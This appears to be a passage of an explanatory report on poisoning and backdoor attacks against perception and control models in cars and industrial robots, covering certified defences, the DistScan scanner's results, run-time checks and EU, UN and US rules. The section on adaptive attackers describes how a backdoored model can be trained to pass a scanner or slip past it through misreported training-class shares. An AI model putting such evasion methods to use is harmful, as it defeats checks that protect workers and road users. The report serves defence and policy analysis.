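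It is unclear how much stronger these guarantees could get. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) calculates how many false labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to corrupt it. If the models are robust, dividing the training data into a few slices can then give a stronger guarantee than dividing it into very many, but the exact calculation works only for very wide networks. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on what any defence can achieve. If the conjecture is true, partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided its models learn from as few examples as possible.

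### Why a vote is hard to use for control

Voting works when models choose from a short list of answers. A steering angle can take any value, so 1,000 models may give 1,000 different angles. Taking the median instead would also limit an attacker. If 250 models are corrupted, the median still lies between the 250th and 750th of the angles, in ranked order, that the models would have given without the attack. But that range may be wide, and a value in the middle of it may be dangerous. If half the models steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the median can steer the vehicle straight into it.

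Each movement also depends on the ones before it. A slightly different command changes the robot's position, so the models vote on a new image, and a guarantee for one decision doesn't cover the whole task. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that COPA, an earlier extension of partition voting to learned policies, searches through every possible sequence of actions. The search works only if the list of actions is fixed and the surroundings always respond in the same way.

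Robots also often have too few demonstrations for such a vote. The attack on industrial arms altered 5 of about 50 demonstrations. Five alterations count as ten changes, so the vote would need a margin of about 20. That would take at least 20 models, even if they all agreed, and each would be trained on only two or three demonstrations.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues use differential privacy instead. They add random noise during training so that no small group of examples can change the finished policy much. The guarantee applies to the average reward:

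average reward after poisoning ≥ e^(−ε) × (average reward without poisoning − b × δ)

Here b is the highest possible reward, while ε and δ measure how much the poisoned examples can change the result of training. If a robot normally earns 80 points, ε is 0.69 and b × δ is close to zero, it will still earn at least 40 on average. The reported guarantees limit the fall in performance to half with up to 7% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008% in earlier work. The method also works for continuous movements. But a robot that places 40 parts correctly instead of 80 still meets the guarantee, which doesn't limit what the robot does with the other 40.

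### Scanning a finished model for backdoors

A buyer who receives only a trained model can't check the data it was trained on, but can scan the model itself. One common type of scanner tries to reconstruct the trigger by searching, for each possible answer, for the smallest patch that makes the model give that answer on every clean image. If most answers need a patch of about 1,000 pixels but "speed limit" needs only 40, the model probably contains a backdoor. This method works best when the trigger is a small, fixed pattern, and Abbasi and colleagues note that it struggles with triggers that change from image to image.

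*Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) proposes DistScan, a scanner that looks for backdoors without searching for the trigger. An object detector first produces many overlapping boxes and then removes the duplicates. DistScan counts how often each class appears among these raw boxes on clean images. In a normal model, each class's share of the boxes roughly matches its share of the training data. Planting a backdoor during training shifts these shares, even when the images contain no trigger.

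DistScan measures the shift with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of shares are identical. Suppose the training data contains 50% cars, 30% people and 20% signs:

- A model whose raw boxes are 49% cars, 31% people and 20% signs has a divergence of about 0.00007.
- A model whose raw boxes are 40% cars, 25% people and 35% signs has a divergence of about 0.014, roughly 200 times as much.

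DistScan flags the model if the divergence exceeds a chosen limit. DistScan needs the raw boxes, a small set of clean images and the share of each class in the training data, but not the model's parameters.

The researchers trained 288 detectors, 216 of them with backdoors that affect every object in the picture. Two types of detector, two image collections and three attacks gave 12 combinations, each with 18 backdoored and 18 clean models.

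| Scanner | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DistScan | 83% to 100% | 0% in 11 combinations, 5.6% in one |
| MIA (works on one of the two detector types) | 0% to 89% | 0% to 67% |
| ODSCAN (reconstructs triggers) | 0% | 0% |

Overall, DistScan found 204 of the 216 backdoored models. The comparison puts ODSCAN at a disadvantage because it was designed to detect local triggers that make a model label one chosen class as another.

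Finding no false alarms among 18 clean models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 19%. The researchers also set each scanner's limit to the value that worked best on the models they were testing, which a buyer can't do. DistScan's accuracy also depends on its settings. It ignores boxes below a minimum confidence of 0.0005, and raising this to 0.001 reduced its accuracy from 95% to 68% for one detector and image collection. In a further test with 360 models, other attacks and two newer detectors, its mean AUROC was 0.87, which was better than the other two scanners but too low to clear a model for use in a car without other checks.

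### Pruning and retraining

If a scanner flags a model, the safest response is to discard it and train a new one on trusted data. When that is too expensive, the developer can try to remove the backdoor. Pruning deletes the neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since some of them may respond only to the trigger. In the small sign reader, this would mean setting v, the weight on the yellow sticker, to zero. Fine-tuning on clean data then restores the accuracy lost on ordinary images.

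An attacker can avoid pruning by training the trigger to use neurons that the model also needs to process ordinary images. Zhou and colleagues showed that fine-tuning alone is unreliable too, by placing a backdoor in the stable parts of a robot model. Many established defences, including one that combines pruning with fine-tuning, were designed for models that give each image a single label. Wang and colleagues point out that object detectors don't work this way.

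### Checks while the machine runs

Run-time checks can work even if the backdoor stays in the model. One such check blurs, darkens or compresses each image in several ways and compares the model's answers, which often change differently when the image contains a trigger. Processing the extra copies takes time. If a camera delivers 20 images a second and the model needs 30 milliseconds for each, only 20 milliseconds are left before the next image arrives. Checking five altered copies would take another 150 milliseconds, so the car would have to use faster hardware or check only some images.

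Other checks depend on the task. Online image cleaning removes suspicious areas from an image before a robot's policy processes it, PROTEA examines a written plan, and ConfGuard compares a maintenance forecast with physical limits. Comparing readings from different sensors helps against false lidar points but hardly at all against fake signs.

A safety function that independently measures the distance to people needs no information about the attack. Of all these defences, it depends least on the learned model, but it prevents only the harms that engineers have defined in advance. Checks on the finished work can find some of the other harms.

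### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers usually test a new defence on attacks that existed before it. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack to get past it. Someone who controls the training can add the scanner's score to the loss:

total loss = L_clean + λ × L_trigger + μ × scanner's score

Training then optimises for a model that works normally, responds to the trigger and passes the scan. The main DistScan experiments used attacks that other researchers had designed without this scanner in mind, so their detection rates don't show how well it would detect such a model. A dishonest supplier might not need the extra term, because DistScan compares the model with the class shares of the training data, which the supplier may report. In the example above, a supplier who claimed 40% cars, 25% people and 35% signs would reduce the backdoored model's divergence to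 zero.

AutoDetect is much worse at finding patches smaller than the size it was set for. On everyday photographs, its AUROC was 0.965 for patches of 25 × 25 pixels, the size it was set for, but 0.527 for patches of 15 × 15 pixels, which is hardly better than guessing. Liezenga and colleagues found no clear link between patch size and the attack's success. The defender can measure smaller squares, which raised the AUROC for 15 × 15 patches to 0.831. Patches of 10 × 10 pixels were still hard to find, even with squares of the same size (0.632).

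Keeping the defence secret gives limited protection, since an attacker can run any published scanner on a copy of the model and adjust the backdoor until it passes. Keeping random numbers secret is more useful. In the original version of partition voting, the sum of an image's pixel values decides its slice, so an attacker could choose the slice by brightening one pixel. Wang and Feizi multiply the pixel values by random weights, which makes the slice much harder to choose. The proof holds with or without the weights, because it already assumes that every poisoned example does the greatest possible damage, so the weights help only when the attacker has more poisoned examples than the proof covers.

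Combining defences also helps less against an adaptive attacker. If two scanners each miss 10% of backdoored models, and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. But if an attacker finds a kind of trigger that neither can detect, the second scanner adds nothing. Abbasi and colleagues recommend layered defences and tests with adaptive attacks. To test the scanning of a supplier's model this way, a separate team would receive the scanner, its settings and enough time to build a backdoor that passes, and would then report how often that backdoor works.

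## Laws and standards for machines and vehicles that use AI

Most companies that test a supplier's model for backdoors do so voluntarily. The EU's AI Act will require some developers to guard against poisoning and evasion, but most machines and vehicles fall under product-safety laws written mainly for conventional software.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act puts its strictest product requirements on "high-risk" AI systems. Its requirement on manipulation, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, is that these systems must be resilient to attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. The article defines model poisoning as the manipulation of pre-trained components used in training, which covers a backdoor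 in a purchased model, although it doesn't use the word "backdoor".

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes output changes that an attacker causes from those that arise naturally. Article 15 of the Act covers ordinary errors and faults in a separate paragraph from attacks. That paragraph also requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A plant monitor that retrains on readings it has classified as normal has this kind of feedback loop.

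Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical thresholds. A developer has to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions but does not have to declare an attack success rate. The European standards that are supposed to supply the detail are late.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

That delay is one reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules. It did so in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), or the Digital Omnibus on AI, which has been in force since 27 July 2026.

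| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in the AI Act, such as safety components in water and electricity supply |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital components |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as lifts; latest date for the matching machinery rules |

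The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex, where cars already were, so Article 15 no longer applies to it directly. Regulated products in Section A must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Most of the Act doesn't apply to those in Section B, and equivalent requirements are supposed to come through each product's own law.

The Commission must now add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect Article 15 and other articles. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, describes the aim as reorganising the duties rather than removing them, but adds that the result depends on what the Commission writes. The Omnibus sets no deadline for equivalent rules for vehicles.

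Article 15 will still apply directly to some plant monitors, such as a model that tracks water pressure to keep a public supply safe. But the AI Act's preamble excludes components used solely for cybersecurity, so the attack detectors that Kravchik and colleagues poisoned might not be covered, even though they protect physical equipment.

It is harder to tell whether an inspection model counts as a safety component. The Omnibus excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, but includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. A camera that checks the colour of gas lighters is clearly excluded, while one that looks for cracks that could leak gas is much more likely to count as a safety component. Even a safety component is high-risk only if the product it belongs to must undergo an independent assessment.

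Existing designs are also exempt. A developer that lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline can keep selling the same type until it significantly changes the design. The Omnibus doesn't settle whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change.

### Machines from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. Most of its duties apply to the manufacturer, and two parts of its safety requirements relate to manipulation.

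The regulation's section "Protection against corruption" requires the manufacturer to identify the software and data that the machine's safety depends on, and to protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must also collect evidence of any change to its software, legitimate or not. This wording is broad enough to cover a model's parameters. It may also cover training data, but the section doesn't mention it, and the data usually stays with the developer.

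The rules on control systems are more relevant to attacks on robots. A control system must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazard. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a hazardous way, including while it is learning. A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and nothing a machine is holding may fall.

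That last requirement fits the backdoor that made industrial arms drop screws in Zhang and colleagues' tests. But the requirements apply only where there is a hazard. Dropping a heavy casting near a worker would be a hazard, but putting a screw in the wrong container probably wouldn't, and in that case the factory would have to rely on its contract.

The regulation requires a stricter assessment by an independent body for machine learning that performs a safety function, such as detecting people, but only if the system has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A manufacturer could argue that a model whose parameters stay fixed after training doesn't evolve. If accepted, this argument would exempt many of the models in this field.

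The consultancy IBF Solutions says that a new standard, EN 50742, shows manufacturers a way to meet both sets of requirements. It focuses on outside interference with a machine's control functions. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that until official standards for AI in machinery exist, manufacturers must base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and must also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. On that advice, a manufacturer would struggle to argue that backdoors are unforeseeable once researchers have published working ones for its type of robot.

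### Vehicles

The Machinery Regulation does not cover motor vehicles. Their main security law is *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). A manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management certificate, valid for at most three years, and then approval for each type of vehicle. The approval authority checks documents and tests a vehicle. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor for attacks and report at least once a year. According to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

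The regulation's list of threats includes software manipulated before an update, interference with sensors, and hardware or software "engineered to enable an attack". The last describes a supplier's backdoor well. The list doesn't name AI or training data, but the manufacturer must consider any other relevant risk as well as every threat listed, and must manage risks from suppliers.

UNECE's rules cover evasion attacks less clearly. They define cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components. A laser aimed at a lidar sensor interferes with a component, but a sticker on a road sign doesn't touch the car. An approval authority could still treat the sticker as a relevant risk, though the text doesn't clearly require it to.

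A newer regulation may deal with such errors differently. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems. They require manufacturers to show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers do this in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the rules include a shared method for validating these vehicles. The rules, numbered 185, cover cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

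A safety case has to cover the car's behaviour whatever its cause, and that includes misreading a sign when no component was hacked. A backdoor could still go unnoticed in the tests.

### The United States

In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of going through this approval system. NHTSA can demand a recall if a vehicle has a safety defect. No federal vehicle-safety rule from 2026 appears to deal with manipulated perception, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

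Recalls can still address security flaws, as Fiat Chrysler's did after the Jeep demonstration. It is harder to say whether a camera model has a safety defect if a sticker can fool it, because every such model can probably be fooled by something.

A Commerce Department rule published in January 2025 bars certain automated-driving software from companies with ties to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. The rule may keep out some suppliers that the government distrusts, but it doesn't require anyone to test AI models from the suppliers it allows.

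The UN forum has also worked on a parallel global regulation under an agreement that the US has joined. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal that includes virtual, track and road testing, a safety case, and monitoring once vehicles are in service. The regulation would bind US manufacturers only if the US wrote it into its own rules.

### Voluntary standards and official advice

Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Four of them matter most here.

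| Standard | Subject | Treatment of learned components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Cybersecurity engineering for vehicles | Nothing specific, but its risk analysis can include them |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles | Covers models and their training data, mainly for errors without an attacker |
| IEC 62443 (a series) | Security of industrial control systems | Nothing specific; protects a model like any other software |
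| ISO 10218 (2025) | Safety of industrial robots | Nothing specific; adds cybersecurity where it affects safety |

*Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the Vehicle Certification Agency, Britain's approval authority, notes that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely to ISO/SAE 21434. A carmaker that follows both could still miss a poisoned dataset, because its AI safety team may look for gaps and honest labelling mistakes while its security team protects the car's software and networks. Someone also needs to consider whether a labelling contractor could have mislabelled data on purpose.

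IEC 62443 divides security work between the plant's owner, the company that integrates its systems and the suppliers of the equipment. Suppliers that follow the standard's development rules must manage the security risks of components they buy. The access controls and integrity checks in the series protect a model file only against later changes, so they don't detect poisoning that happened during training.

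Official guidance addresses learned components more directly. In May 2025, CISA, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance on AI data security. It identifies the data supply chain, maliciously altered data and drift as the main risks, and recommends signatures and provenance records. In December 2025, CISA and its partners published guidance on AI in operational technology. It advises plant operators to press suppliers for information about the AI in their products, keep people responsible for decisions and plan for the AI's failure. It also advises against letting large language models make safety decisions. Neither document is binding, but a factory can write the same requirements into a contract.

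### A purchased model with a backdoor

Suppose a robot maker in the EU buys a pre-trained model, fine-tunes it and sells the finished arms to a factory in 2029. The model contains a backdoor like the one Zhou and colleagues built, with a blue mug as the trigger. When the mug is in view, the arm drops a heavy casting. A separate laser scanner, which uses no machine learning, stops the arm when anyone comes close.

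The robot maker has the clearest duties. The Machinery Regulation makes it responsible for the whole machine, including the parts it bought. The maker must assess the risks, design the arm to withstand foreseeable attacks, and prevent the casting from falling. The Cyber Resilience Act requires it to take due care that third-party components don't compromise the product's security. None of these rules explicitly requires a backdoor scan. The duty to protect software from corruption helps little here because the model was already corrupt when it arrived, so a log of later changes wouldn't reveal the problem.

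The requirements modelled on Article 15 might not apply to this arm, even after August 2028. They cover only high-risk AI, which the Omnibus confirms means a safety component in a product that must undergo independent assessment. The model could count as a safety component, because its failure endangers people. But an ordinary industrial arm doesn't need independent assessment, and the scanner, not the model, performs the safety function. On this reading, because the robot maker sensibly kept safety separate from the learned model, the only EU requirements that mention model poisoning don't cover the model.

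The model supplier's duties are much less certain. It isn't a manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation unless it sells the model as a safety component. For other high-risk systems, Article 25 of the AI Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier commits to provide the necessary information and technical access. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. But Article 25 doesn't apply directly to machinery, and it isn't on the list of articles that the Commission must reflect in the new machinery rules. Three other routes remain:

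- If the model is general-purpose, its developer must give customers technical documentation, with exceptions for open-source releases. A model built only to move robot arms may not qualify.
- If the supplier sells the model as software, the Cyber Resilience Act may apply. Whether a file of parameters is software in the Act's sense is open to argument.
- If the supplier planted the backdoor deliberately, it has probably committed a crime. If it passed on someone else's backdoor without knowing, it probably hasn't.

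The factory must give its workers safe equipment and follow the robot maker's instructions. It has no evident duty to examine the model, and usually can't. If it retrains the arm, it may take on the manufacturer's duties, which fall on anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine. The Machinery Regulation counts a change as substantial only if it affects safety in a way the manufacturer didn't plan for and requires new protective measures. A factory that unknowingly trains the arm on poisoned demonstrations sees no need for such measures, so it may not realise that it has taken on those duties.

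No one in this chain clearly has to search the model for a backdoor before the arm goes into service. The suppliers of the model's training data have even fewer duties than the model supplier. If the robot maker finds the backdoor, it must correct its own arms, but it is unclear whether anyone must warn the other companies that bought the same model. A carmaker in the same position would have a more explicit duty, because UNECE rules require it to manage supplier risks and list software built to enable an attack as a threat.

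The EU's new product liability rules, which cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. If the casting injures a worker, the worker could claim from the robot maker without proving negligence, and possibly from the model supplier as the maker of a defective component. The worker would still need evidence of the defect. The Machinery Regulation requires some machines to keep data on safety decisions for a year, but only from software that performs a safety function. This arm has no such software, so there may be no record of the mug.
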